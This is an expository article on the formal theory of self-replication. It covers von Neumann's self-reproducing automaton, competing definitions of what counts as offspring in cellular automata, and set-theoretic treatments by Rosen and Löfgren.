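# Formal models of self-replication and what makes a structure its own offspring

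## What it means for something to be its own offspring

Self-replication is the process by which an object produces other objects that count as copies of it, as a bacterium does when it divides. The formal study of self-replication began with the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could do it too. He was interested in the logic of the process rather than its biochemistry. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, presents von Neumann's question as asking what kind of logical organization is enough for an automaton, a machine that runs by fixed rules, to direct its own reproduction. Arthur Burks, a logician who had edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished book on the subject, thought the question was imprecise as stated. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, quotes his warning that it "admits to trivial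 versions as well as interesting ones".

A page placed on a photocopier brings about a second page that looks like it, is a separate sheet, and can be copied in turn to make a third. Hardly anyone would say the page reproduces itself, since the copier makes the copy, but it takes some care to say which clause of a definition of self-reproduction the page fails.

### Turing machines and cellular automata

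A Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in the 1930s, is an automaton with a finite control unit that works on a tape of squares, and the tape can grow without limit. At each step the unit reads the symbol on one square. A finite table then determines, from that symbol and the unit's current state, what the unit writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine with a single working state can add one to a number written in strokes. It moves right when it reads a stroke, and when it reads a blank it writes a stroke and halts. If it starts at the left end of 111, it leaves 1111. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other Turing machine when given its description and input on the tape. A system has computational universality if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

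Langton reconstructs why von Neumann turned to Turing machines. If organisms reproduce by means of biochemical machinery, that machinery follows a definite sequence of steps, or an algorithm, and a Turing machine can perform any algorithm that some machine can perform. A Turing machine that reproduced itself would therefore make it plausible that natural reproduction is algorithmic. But an ordinary Turing machine only writes symbols on a tape, and a string of symbols is not a second Turing machine. To reproduce, a machine has to make its product out of the same stuff that it is made of.

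Von Neumann tried two worlds for modeling self-replication. The first, as Burks describes it, is an endless lake with an unlimited supply of drifting switches, delays, girders, cutters, welders, sensors and artificial hands. A machine made of the same parts floats among them, picks up the ones it needs and assembles them. Burks thought the motion of the parts was more trouble than it was worth, because it was too far from real chemistry to be interesting and too far from logic to be useful. The second world is the cellular automaton, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested to von Neumann.

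A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states. All cells update together at each step, and a cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its neighbours. One of the states is blank, or quiescent, and a blank cell whose neighbours are all blank stays blank. Sipper illustrates the idea in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* with the parity rule. Every cell is 0 or 1, and its neighbours are the four cells that share an edge with it. A cell becomes 1 if the sum of its own value and its neighbours' values is odd, and 0 if the sum is even. A lone 1 in an empty grid turns into a plus sign of five 1s after one step. After two steps there are five isolated 1s, one in the original position and four others two cells away from it.

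Von Neumann's rule is far more elaborate, with 29 states per cell. A "machine" in these models is a pattern of states within the grid. Langton uses "self-reproducing automaton" to mean the pattern, not the grid.

### Four terms and four demands

Because the rules of these worlds are explicit, we can list what replication relates. Let P be the parent, E the environment (everything else present at the start) and F the dynamical law, the fixed rule by which the whole world changes from one moment to the next. P has replicated if running P and E together under F for some number of steps produces a result that contains an offspring O standing in the right relation to P. Whether a pattern is self-replicating therefore depends on its environment and the law. The lone 1 that becomes five under the parity rule never changes under a rule that leaves every cell as it is, and a constructing machine can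 do nothing on a lake without parts.

As for the right relation, definitions combine four demands in different proportions:

1. The parent causes the offspring.
2. The offspring resembles the parent.
3. The offspring is a distinct object.
4. The offspring can replicate in turn.

In an otherwise blank grid, everything that happens depends on the parent's presence, so testing causation by removing the parent and checking whether the offspring still appears rules out nothing. Langton objects that the lone 1 under the parity rule "got reproduced" by the rule and did not reproduce itself. He therefore asks that responsibility for the offspring lie primarily, though not necessarily totally, with the parent's actions, since replicating molecules also exploit the physics around them. "Primarily" is a matter of degree, and Tim Taylor treated it as one in his 1999 doctoral thesis. Freitas and Merkle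 (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report his scale, on which some objects explicitly encode the procedure for their own reproduction, while for others the procedure is implicit in the physical laws.

Replication differs from growth in that the copy is distinct from the original. In a single row of cells where a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1, the pattern 11 becomes 1111 after one step. The result contains two copies of 11 side by side, but most people would say that one thing has got longer. The computer scientists Jason Lohn and James Reggia deal with such cases by requiring that the first replica become isolated from its parent within a finite time, in a definition quoted in Nehaniv's *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds* (2005).

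If O is an exact copy of P, and its surroundings match those in which P began, then a deterministic law that is the same everywhere must take O through the same history, so O will also reproduce. There is no such guarantee when the copy is inexact or when earlier copies already crowd the space. Sipper reports that in the early 1970s John Case studied machines that construct distorted versions of themselves. Some of these machines eventually have a sterile descendant. In others the same form recurs only every *n* generations, so when *n* = 2 a machine is a copy of its grandparent but not of its parent. Case's work also showed that many such questions are undecidable. Even for a machine known to have no sterile descendants, no algorithm can decide in every case whether its line is periodic.

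Edward F. Moore's 1962 definition rests almost entirely on resemblance and number. A pattern C, alone in a blank grid, is self-reproducing if for every N there is some later time at which the grid holds at least N copies of C. This requires proliferation, meaning unbounded growth in the number of copies, but does not specify what does the copying. The lone 1 under the parity rule meets the definition, producing 25 isolated 1s after ten steps and 125 after forty-two. Lohn and Reggia keep Moore's condition and add that the pattern must have more than one non-blank cell, must change its shape while it replicates, and must itself create the replicas. These additions exclude the lone 1, though a condition on the number of cells may not address the root of Langton's complaint.

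### What "resembles" can mean

An offspring can't be identical to its parent in every respect, because it is in a different place. The strictest usable definition therefore requires the two to be identical up to a shift, meaning that every cell matches when one pattern is slid over the other. Lohn and Reggia also allow the copy to be rotated, which complicates the definition when cell states have a direction. Von Neumann's cells, for example, include transmission elements that pass a signal in one direction only. A quarter turn clockwise must therefore replace right-pointing elements with downward-pointing ones as well as move them. If the elements are moved but keep their original directions, the copy has the right outline but does not work.

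If function matters more than shape, a definition can require offspring to have the same function as the parent or belong to the same class, just as a kitten counts as a cat's offspring because both are cats. A definition can also use a distance d(P, O) between patterns and accept O as a copy when the distance is small. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn took this distance-based approach. In *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) describe the result as extending Moore's criterion to grade how well two configurations match in space and time, without requiring exact copies.

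A small example shows how much the choice matters. Let the parent be an L of four 1s, with three in a column and the fourth to the right of the bottom one. Suppose that under the law any vertical run of three 1s sends out a signal at regular intervals, and that sending this signal is the function in question. Let d be the smallest number of cells at which two patterns differ when one is slid over the other. The results for three candidate offspring are as follows.

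| Standard of resemblance | The L, shifted | The L after a quarter turn | The column without its foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical up to a shift | copy | no copy | no copy |
| Identical up to a shift or rotation | copy | copy | no copy |
| Same function | copy | no copy | copy |
| Same class (connected patterns of three or four 1s) | copy | copy | copy |
| d at most 1 | copy (d = 0) | no copy (d = 4) | copy (d = 1) |

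Under the distance in the last row, a damaged L counts as a better copy than a perfect L on its side. If we allow rotations when finding the best fit, the perfect L is the better copy, with a distance of 0 compared with 1 for the damaged L.

With a tolerance, unlike with exact identity, a copy of a copy may not count as a copy of the original. If each offspring may differ from its parent at one cell, a descendant after twenty generations may differ from the founder at twenty. Anyone applying Moore's count then has to decide whether to count copies of the founder or copies of the immediate predecessor. The tolerance must also stay well below the size of the pattern, because with a tolerance of four, a patch of empty grid would count as a copy of the L.

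### Replication and reproduction

Evolution requires variation among offspring, while exact copying excludes it, and several authors use separate words for the two processes. Sipper uses "replication" for a developmental process that ends in an exact duplicate, and "reproduction" for an evolutionary process in which operators such as mutation and crossover introduce variety. He notes that most of the literature treats the words as synonyms. Sayama and Nehaniv emphasize heredity. In their usage, replication yields exact copies, while reproduction allows copies to vary and to pass on the variations.

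They take this condition from von Neumann, who required that a self-reproducer be capable of inheritable mutation. The condition can require only the capacity to mutate, because von Neumann's own automaton, as they point out, contains no source of variability. It still qualifies because, if something altered the right part of the parent, the offspring would carry the alteration.

Sayama and Nehaniv divide von Neumann's problem into two questions: how a mechanism can produce something at least as complex as itself, and how complexity can rise over many generations. Exact replication may answer the first, but it does not help with the second, because a perfect copy is exactly as complex as its parent. Sayama and Nehaniv connect the second question with Barry McMullin's work on von Neumann and the evolutionary growth of complexity.

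Even exact replication is hard to define. Nehaniv's 2005 article reports an argument by Nehaniv and Dautenhahn that in the accepted models, including von Neumann's and Langton's, the grid rarely holds two copies of the original configuration at the moment when everyone agrees that reproduction has taken place. It certainly does not when the first offspring is complete, because the parent is by then at another stage of its own cycle. Moore's definition, which is applied to the grid at a single moment, can therefore exclude a case of reproduction that any observer would recognize. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn suggested that inexact copies of one "species" should count, and that the copies need not all exist at once, which amounts to comparing the offspring at one time with the parent at another. For example, a child that has yet to grow up is still its parent's offspring, although the two never match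 at any single instant.

The suggestion depends on already knowing what belongs to the same species and where one individual stops and the next begins. Nehaniv judged that artificial systems lacked adequate formal definitions of both, while biologists still disputed their own. Nineteen years later, Sayama and Nehaniv still called the question of the individual deep and difficult. Moore's blank border is a convenient substitute for an answer to it. Sexual reproduction adds a further complication. As Sipper recounts, Paul Vitányi designed cellular automata in the 1970s in which the offspring recombines its parents' characteristics, so there is no single P for O to match.

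### Kolmogorov complexity

Saying that an offspring is "as complex as" its parent requires a measure of complexity, and Nehaniv names Kolmogorov complexity as one that could make the idea of unbounded growth in complexity precise. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed universal machine. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. A million repetitions of 01 have low complexity because a short program with a loop prints them. The record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to two million, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can have such a program. Changing the universal machine alters K by at most a constant that does not depend on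 the string. No algorithm computes K in general, so one can exhibit a short program but often cannot prove that none is shorter.

If the offspring O is an exact copy of the parent P, K(O | P) is tiny, about the length of the instruction to output the input. But K(O | P) is also small when O is an empty patch of grid, whatever the parent was, so a small value does not make O a copy. Requiring K(P | O) to be small as well, so that a short program could recover the parent from the offspring, rules out the empty patch unless the parent is very simple. A photographic negative still meets both requirements, as does a complete blueprint of a machine if short programs can derive each from the other, though nobody would consider the blueprint the machine's offspring.

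## Von Neumann's automaton, which uses its description twice

Suppose a machine carries a full plan of what it builds. If it is to build a copy of itself, the copy must carry the plan too, so the plan has to describe a machine with a plan inside it. The plan must then contain a plan of itself, which must contain another, without end. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), a review of research on how bacteria control their size, describes this regress for a factory in which one machine builds all the others by following instructions. A new factory needs its own instructions, so there must be instructions for copying the instructions, and the set becomes infinite.

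The regress also appears as a shortage of space. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) describes a machine in a cellular automaton by enclosing it in a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high and listing numbers. Six numbers give the rectangle's position and size, and one number for each of the αβ cells gives that cell's state. Commas separate the αβ + 6 numbers and a period ends the list. Every number and punctuation mark takes at least one cell, so the description fills at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine in a square of 10 by 10 cells therefore needs at least 212 cells for its description, but the square has only 100. A bigger machine doesn't help, because if the machine takes up m cells without its description and the description takes up ℓ, describing both requires ℓ ≥ 2(m + ℓ) + 12, which no positive ℓ satisfies.

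The calculation assumes that the list spells out every cell. A compressed code could be shorter than the pattern it describes, and the recursion theorem of computability theory guarantees that some programs can obtain their own full text. Von Neumann thought many variants of the list were possible but knew of none that removed the difficulty directly, so he avoided it instead.

### One description, two uses

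Von Neumann's solution uses a description that covers the machine but not the description itself. The machine follows the description to build a second machine, and it also copies the description mark by mark, without interpreting it. However long the description is, the machine repeats the same few operations, reading a mark, writing the same mark in the corresponding place and moving to the next. A copier of fixed size can therefore duplicate a description much larger than itself. Von Neumann regarded this as the step that overcomes the natural expectation that a machine must be more complex than anything it makes.

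He presented the outline in a lecture in 1948. The letters below are his, and E and F stand for machines, not for the environment and the dynamical law. Writing I(X) for a description of the machine X, we can list the parts that von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, combines:

- A is a universal constructor. Given I(X), it builds X from loose parts floating around it.
- B is a copier. Given I(X), it makes a second I(X).
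- C is a control unit. It starts A, then starts B, inserts the new I(X) into the new X, and separates the product from the rest.
- D is A, B and C joined together.

X can be any machine made from a fixed catalogue of about a dozen kinds of part. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* traces the idea of A to Turing's universal machine, which also works from a finite description. Every machine that A is meant to build this way has a slot for a tape. I(X) specifies where the slot is but not what will go into it.

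D does nothing without a description. Supply it with I(D), its own, and call the result E. E then replicates as follows:

1. C starts A. A reads I(D) as instructions and builds a second D, whose slot is empty.
2. C starts B. B reads I(D) as a row of marks and makes a second I(D).
3. C puts the second I(D) into the slot of the second D and cuts the new machine loose.

There are now two machines, each consisting of D and I(D). *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) emphasizes the role of C, the supervisory unit that determines, at each stage, whether the machine treats the same tape as an algorithm to carry out or as a physical structure to copy blindly.

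In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann had the automaton copy its description before building its offspring. B consumes one description and produces two, and A consumes one of those as it builds. C attaches the remaining description to the offspring, which leaves the parent as D without a description. Each cycle therefore starts and ends with one complete replicator and adds one spent machine, so the line would fail Moore's demand for unlimited copies. Burks observes in an editorial note to the lectures that if B makes three descriptions instead of two, the process ends with two complete replicators.

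*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) discusses why neither A nor B counts as self-replicating alone, even though each produces something that resembles what it started with. If A has its own description, it builds another A but doesn't copy the description, so the second A can build nothing until somebody supplies a new tape from outside. B copies whatever description it has, but the description doesn't copy itself, and no second B appears. The table shows the results of various combinations.

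| Machine | Description supplied | Product | What the product can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I(A) | A | nothing, because it has no description |
| B | I(B) | I(B) | nothing, because it is only a row of marks |
| D | I(A) | A with I(A) | build one more A, which has no description |
| D | I(D) | D with I(D) | the same again |

Von Neumann argued that the steps of the construction have a definite order, so it isn't circular even though C has to handle a product that includes C. D is complete before I(D) is written, and inserting I(D) doesn't change D, so the description remains accurate. In 1949 he made the related point that he had defined A, B and C for an arbitrary X, and only afterwards chosen X to be the machine made of A, B and C.

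So the self in this case is E, the machine together with its description. The offspring must include the description because a bare D cannot replicate. A definition based only on the machine would accept a bare D as the offspring, since any two bare Ds are identical. A builds the offspring's machine from materials in the environment by following the tape, without examining the parent's machinery, while B copies the tape directly. The offspring therefore inherits its design only through the description.

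Besides having the right structure, the offspring must stay inactive until it is complete. A builds it piece by piece, and if the finished pieces began to run while others were missing, they could wreck the rest of the construction. The parent finishes by sending a single stimulus to a particular point in the offspring, which starts it running.

### The extra machine F

D can also build any other machine, F, if it is given I(D+F), a description of D and F together. A builds a D and an F, and B copies I(D+F) for the new D. Von Neumann called D with this longer description E_F. E_F replicates itself and also makes an F. He compared F to an enzyme and the description to a gene, though he conceded that a real gene probably holds only some general cues rather than a complete description of what it helps to produce.

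Whether F is part of the offspring or a by-product is partly a matter of convention, and von Neumann treats it both ways. The first E_F doesn't need its own F, but its offspring comes with one. If F counts as part of the individual, the first parent differs from its offspring, and exact replication begins a generation later.

F matters most for heredity. Suppose an accident changes one mark in the tape's description of F, so that it describes a slightly different machine, F′. A builds D and F′, B copies the changed tape, and all later generations make F′ too. A change in the description of D also reaches the offspring, but usually leaves it unable to replicate. The change to F is the kind of inheritable mutation that von Neumann required of a self-reproducer. He offered this requirement in 1949 as a way of excluding growing crystals.

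Damage to the machine has different consequences. If a parent's F loses a part, the offspring still gets a sound F, because A builds it from the tape, not from the parent's F. The same is true of damage to D that leaves D working. More serious damage to D may stop replication or, as von Neumann says, completely misdirect it. Damage to B can be inherited indirectly. If B miscopies one mark in the description of F, the offspring's tape carries the error. The offspring also has a sound B, which A built from the parent's correct tape, and this B will copy the error accurately. In the 1948 version, A builds before B copies, so this offspring still has the old F, and F′ first appears among its own offspring.

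The arrangement allows for evolution. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, argues that it confines the description of the replication process to one stretch of tape, so that mutations elsewhere are guaranteed not to interfere with replication. "Guaranteed" seems a little strong, because this holds only as long as no variant of F interferes with D. An F′ that sent stray signals into D could stop it from replicating, even though the description of D was unchanged.

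The effect of a mutation also depends on the kind of description on the tape. In 1949 von Neumann preferred a list of consecutive building steps to an inventory of parts and connections. Taylor notes that such recipes have an evolutionary advantage because a change to an early step can alter the whole result, while a change to a late step makes a fine adjustment. Von Neumann's later plan for the cellular version returned to something closer to an inventory, with a number for the state of each cell. Most single changes to such a list alter a single cell.

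### The 29-state automaton

Von Neumann began writing up the cellular version in the autumn of 1952 and worked on it for about a year. Each cell is in one of 29 states and interacts with the four cells that share an edge with it. One state is blank. Sixteen are transmission states, which carry pulses in one of four directions. These are ordinary or special, and each kind may or may not be carrying a pulse. Four are confluent states, which combine, split or delay pulses. The remaining eight are sensitized states, which a cell passes through while it is under construction.

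A pulse that arrives at a blank cell sensitizes it, and the pattern of pulses and gaps over the next few steps determines which working state it takes. A special pulse erases an ordinary transmission cell or a confluent cell, making it blank, and an ordinary pulse does the same to a special transmission cell. A machine can use these two processes to extend an arm of transmission cells across blank territory, set cells to the required states, and withdraw the arm by erasing it.

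The tape is a row of cells in which a blank cell stands for 0 and a quiet transmission cell pointing downward stands for 1. To read a cell, the machine sends pulses around a long loop of transmission cells that passes through it, and the pulses come back altered in a way that depends on that cell's state. The tape does not move, so the machine lengthens the loop to read the next cell.

The description also specifies the offspring's displacement from the parent. If every generation uses the same displacement, the descendants form an evenly spaced line and never overlap. A parent that reproduces repeatedly has to change the displacement each time, or it would try to build its second offspring on top of its first. Von Neumann thought that suitable arithmetical rules could keep an entire family tree from colliding. The area around the parent must also be free of other active patterns for as far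 as the family is to spread. Whereas the lake of drifting parts supplies raw materials, the grid supplies blank cells, and the dynamical law allows any of them to be converted into any working state.

Von Neumann died in 1957, leaving a manuscript that ended before the tape unit was complete. Its errors ranged from slips to faults that required considerable redesign. Burks dealt with these and finished the automaton in a new final chapter, and the book came out in 1966. Sipper, in *Artificial Self-Replication*, reports that two years later E. F. Codd achieved the same kind of replication with only eight states per cell.

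According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, John Kemeny estimated in 1955 that one of von Neumann's machines with its tape would take up about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the time could simulate. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first full implementation in 1995. They added three states, partly to help signals cross. Their machine needs about 63 billion steps to replicate, which would take two years at a thousand steps per second, and they published it without having seen it finish. Simulators can now run it in minutes by storing and reusing the results of recurring patterns. Nobili, William Buckley and Adam Goucher later produced smaller and faster designs, as well as one that uses only the original 29 states.

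| Implementation | States per cell | Cells in the machine | Cells in the tape | Steps to replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63.4 billion |
| Nobili, 2007 | 32 | 5,313 | 56,325 | 9.59 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

Kemeny's estimate was about right, since Buckley's 29-state machine and tape total roughly 313,000 cells. The table also shows that the tape's size depends heavily on the coding. The tape is 23 times as large as the machine it describes in the 1995 design, but only a little over twice as large in the 2012 design. In every case the description is still larger than the machine, as expected from von Neumann's count of numbers and commas.

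The 1995 machine can replicate only once because, unlike the others in the table, it doesn't return to its original configuration afterwards. All of the machines are fragile. *From Idea to Reality* points out that von Neumann's design ignores fuel and energy and includes no means of self-repair, so external damage could easily disable the machine.

### Replication by self-inspection

Von Neumann also considered self-replication without a stored description. In 1949 he imagined a machine shop with a tool that can examine any object, list its parts and their connections, and build another one from the list. If the object is the tool itself, the result is close to self-replication. He preferred a stored description because it was simpler. A chain of marks has an obvious reading order, whereas a machine's parts are connected in all directions, which makes it hard even to track which parts the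 tool has already recorded.

By 1952 von Neumann had a more fundamental objection. A copier finds out what state a cell is in by stimulating it and observing the response. A tape can be designed to respond to such tests without side effects. But a working machine is reactive, so testing one cell could change others that the copier hasn't reached yet. The copier would then record a machine that its own tests had altered.

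He also thought it very likely that direct copying would lead to logical contradictions like Richard's paradox. Suppose we list every expression in a language that defines a function from the whole numbers to 0 or 1. The expression "the function whose value at n is the opposite of the nth function's value at n" defines such a function, so it should be on the list, but its function differs from every function defined by the list. Burks shows that this argument has a parallel structure to Turing's proof about the halting problem, which establishes that no machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually stop. But Burks admits he doesn't know exactly what von Neumann had in mind. The connection to copying is not obvious, because both arguments concern what functions or machines do over an unlimited run of inputs or steps, while a copier needs only to find out which parts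 a finite machine has and how they fit together.

In the 1970s Richard Laing designed machines that do replicate by inspection. As Sipper describes them, they are chains of simple units that slide along one another, and each unit is either active or passive. An active unit can detect the state of the passive unit it touches, change that state, or slide on to the next unit. One chain can thus read another much as a Turing machine reads its tape. The replicating machine produces its description during the process and interprets it as it goes. Freitas and Merkle summarize several of Laing's strategies:

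- Begin with two identical machines, one active and one passive. The active machine reads the passive one twice and builds one machine of each kind, so that the pair has replicated.
- Begin with two machines, which may differ. One reads and duplicates the other, and then they exchange the active and passive roles.
- Begin with one machine that has a built-in part for constructing all of the machine except that part. The machine constructs this partial copy, reads it, infers what the missing part must be, and adds it.

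In the last strategy, the machine can infer the missing part because that part's function is known. After reading the partial copy, the machine can work out what sort of part would build exactly that copy. This built-in part is arguably still a stored plan of most of the machine, but no plan of the part itself exists beforehand.

These designs show that a machine can replicate without a complete stored description of itself. They don't refute von Neumann's point about reactivity, because in each of them an active machine reads something that stays still, whether a passive twin, a partner that has temporarily gone passive or a partial copy that isn't yet running. The passive machine serves as a tape on which each part stands for itself. Conversely, Taylor observes that when the copier in von Neumann's automaton reads the tape, it is already performing self-inspection on the one component that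 is easy to inspect.

Whether a machine can inspect more than its tape depends on the cellular automaton's rules. Freitas and Merkle explain that a machine in the 29-state grid can't send out an arm to identify every cell state in another machine. That would require different rules, and even then the arm might have to break into the other machine and repair it on the way out. In the 1990s, Morita and Imai designed a cellular automaton whose rules allow inspection, in which a worm-like pattern generates a code from its own shape.

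Inspection also changes what offspring inherit. If a parent has lost a part from its F, an inspector records F without it, and the offspring lacks the part too. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon*, an engineering paper, observes that this effectively implies Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit changes their parents' bodies acquired, and that nature has no analogue of it. Laing thought self-inspection would be so useful that its absence from nature, if it is absent, would be interesting in itself.

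One possible reason is that inspection is worse for evolution. Von Neumann never proved this, as Taylor notes. Taylor argues that a machine that replicates by inspecting itself generally won't have a region, like the description of F, where mutations are sure to leave replication intact. A designer could add an F to an inspecting machine, but every variant of F would then have to stay static while the machine read it.

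## Functions and programs that produce themselves

In 1959, ten years after von Neumann's Illinois lectures, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing automaton leads to a paradox. Mathematicians often identify a machine with its behaviour function, the rule that gives its output for each input. If a machine makes another machine of exactly the same kind, one of its outputs is the machine itself. The function is then one of its own values, or a member of its own range. Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, quotes Rosen's conclusion that the notion of such an automaton "appears to contain an internal inconsistency".

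One difficulty with a function that returns itself is order. To specify a function, we say which output goes with each input, so we need the possible inputs and outputs first. If the function is one of its own outputs, it has to be available before anyone has specified it. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar claim in 1921, that no function can be its own argument.

Rosen's argument seems to apply to von Neumann's automaton. Given the description I(D), the machine D builds another D, so if D is a function, D is one of its own values. But von Neumann's construction isn't circular, and programmers have run it on computers. Either D shouldn't be treated as a function, or functions of this kind are less paradoxical than they look.

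### Loops of membership

Set theory makes Rosen's worry precise. A function is a set of ordered pairs ⟨input, output⟩, and an ordered pair is itself a set. The most common way to code it, due to Kazimierz Kuratowski, is ⟨x, y⟩ = {{x}, {x, y}}. Suppose a function Φ returns Φ when given some input A. Then the pair ⟨A, Φ⟩ is a member of Φ. Writing ∈ for "is a member of", we get

Φ ∈ {A, Φ} ∈ ⟨A, Φ⟩ ∈ Φ.

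So Φ is a member of a member of a member of itself. Many versions of set theory exclude such loops with an axiom that Löfgren calls the axiom of restriction. Under this axiom, every non-empty set S has at least one member that shares no member with S. The set {Φ, {A, Φ}, ⟨A, Φ⟩} violates the axiom because each of its members contains another.

Rosen was therefore right if we accept the axiom of restriction. Without it, the loop is strange but involves no contradiction. Löfgren objects only that Rosen claimed an inconsistency without saying which theory it was in.

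In 1966 S. G. Guttman proposed a simpler solution, claiming that there is no logical difficulty if the parent Φ\* produces an offspring Φ that differs from it even slightly. Löfgren found a counterexample in which the offspring does everything the parent does and something more. The parent produces Φ from the input A, so ⟨A, Φ⟩ is in Φ\*. Every pair in Φ\* is also in Φ, so Φ contains ⟨A, Φ⟩, a pair that includes Φ itself, and the same loop appears.

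This shows that Guttman's claim does not hold in general, but some small differences do avoid the loop. For example, Φ can return a blank when given A and agree with its parent on every other input. But the offspring then lacks the ability that made its parent interesting.

Letting every generation differ from the one before doesn't help. Suppose Φ₀ produces Φ₁, Φ₁ produces Φ₂, and so on forever. Each function lies three steps of membership inside its parent. If we collect all these functions and the sets between them, every member of the collection contains another member, which the axiom of restriction forbids. So if machines are functions and the axiom holds, every line of machines that make machines must eventually end. It is hard to believe that an axiom about sets could establish this about machines, which suggests that the mistake is identifying machines with functions.

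### Complete self-reproduction

Lars Löfgren kept the identification and gave up the axiom. He started from a similarity between reproduction and explanation: someone who can reproduce an object has, in a sense, understood it. In his notation, a function π₂ reproduces an entity π₁ if, given π₁ as input, it goes through a sequence of constructs that ends in π₁. We can then ask what reproduces π₂, and what reproduces that, and so on. Löfgren wanted to know whether such a chain can close on itself, and distinguished two ways in which it might:

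- **Symbiotic self-reproduction** involves two distinct entities, π₁ and π₂. Given π₂, π₁ yields a sequence that ends in π₂. Given π₁, π₂ yields a sequence that ends in π₁. Larger circles are possible too.
- **Atomic self-reproduction** involves a single entity π. Given π, it yields the sequence whose only term is π, so that π(π) = π.

Both imply loops. In the atomic case, the pair ⟨π, π⟩ is a member of π. By Kuratowski's coding this pair is {{π}, {π, π}}, which is just {{π}}, because listing a member twice adds nothing. Hence

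π ∈ {π} ∈ {{π}} ∈ π.

In the symbiotic case, let s be the sequence ending in π₂ and t the sequence ending in π₁. Then ⟨π₂, s⟩ is in π₁ and ⟨π₁, t⟩ is in π₂, so

π₂ ∈ {π₂} ∈ ⟨π₂, s⟩ ∈ π₁ ∈ {π₁} ∈ ⟨π₁, t⟩ ∈ π₂.

This second loop requires only that each entity accept the other as input. The outputs s and t can create a further loop, so arguments, which worried Wittgenstein, and values, which worried Rosen, are separate sources of the same problem.

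Löfgren's first main result is that von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory (NBG), taken without the axiom of restriction, can't prove that a symbiotic or atomic self-reproducer exists. Logicians had already shown that if NBG is consistent, it stays consistent when we add either the axiom or its negation. A proof that a self-reproducer exists would produce a loop and so refute the axiom, which NBG can't do if it is consistent. NBG can't rule out self-reproducers either. In a footnote, Löfgren credits the logician Dana Scott with pointing out that Ernst Specker's method for building models of set theory shows that atomic and various symbiotic forms are consistent with NBG.

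The second result concerns New Foundations, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine devised, and uses a stricter definition of atomic self-reproduction. The entity π must contain exactly one pair, and must relate π not only to ⟨π⟩ but also to ⟨π, π⟩, ⟨π, π, π⟩ and so on, so that a reproducer can repeat its work. Löfgren proves that π meets this definition if and only if π = {π}, meaning that π is a set whose only member is itself. Logicians call such a set a Quine individual. It is easy to check that a Quine individual reproduces itself:

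⟨π, π⟩ = {{π}, {π, π}} = {{π}} = {π} = π.

The only member of π is therefore the pair ⟨π, π⟩, and π, read as a function, sends π to π. Scott proved in 1962 that if New Foundations is consistent, the existence of a Quine individual can be neither proved nor disproved in it, so we can add atomic self-reproduction to the theory as an independent axiom.

We may assume complete self-reproduction but can't construct it. It is also a rather weak model of replication. A bacterium that divides leaves two bacteria, but in π(π) = π the same set is there before and after the function acts, so atomic self-reproduction doesn't meet the requirement that the offspring be a distinct object. The equivalence with Quine individuals also depends on Kuratowski's coding of pairs. Under Norbert Wiener's older coding, which keeps the two places of a pair distinct even when the same thing fills both, a Quine individual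 is not a function that sends itself to itself.

Löfgren uses the word "complete" to distinguish this kind of self-reproduction from the kind von Neumann studied. Von Neumann's automaton needs parts supplied from outside and something that can already interpret its description, and an account of how it reproduces takes both for granted. Biologists likewise explain cell division by mechanisms that work in suitable surroundings. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study on self-replicating systems, cites John Kemeny's remark that if reproduction means creation out of nothing, machines can't reproduce, but neither can people. Löfgren agreed that ordinary self-reproduction involves no logical difficulty.

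Löfgren thought complete self-reproduction might still matter to biology. He believed that explaining how the ability to reproduce evolved, and not merely how a cell uses it, requires an account of reproduction that doesn't presuppose reproduction, and hence new axioms. This doesn't seem to follow. An account of how replicators arose from chemicals that did not replicate would start with those chemicals, so its chain of explanations would not need to be circular. Löfgren left open whether a formal theory of evolution is possible.

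### Solving f(f) = f

Later writers studied the atomic case as the equation f(f) = f, in which f is the function, the input and the output. In *Ouroboros avatars* (2011), Soto-Andrade, Jaramillo and colleagues collected examples of the equation from logic and biology and named it after the ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail.

The equation has an easy solution in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any function can take any function as input, including itself. The identity function returns whatever it receives, so it returns itself when given itself. But it would also return any other input, so this solution is somewhat like the page on the photocopier, which is copied because the machine copies any page.

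Outside a formal language, it is harder to find a collection of functions that can all act on one another. If a set D has at least two members, there are more functions from D to D than members of D, so the functions can't all be members. In the early 1970s Scott avoided this problem by admitting only functions that are continuous in a suitable sense. He began with a space D₀, took the continuous functions on it as a second space D₁, the continuous functions on D₁ as a third, and so on. Each space fits inside the next, and in the limit he obtained a space that matches the space of its own continuous functions. Soto-Andrade and colleagues say that the Ouroboros equation at least makes sense in this space.

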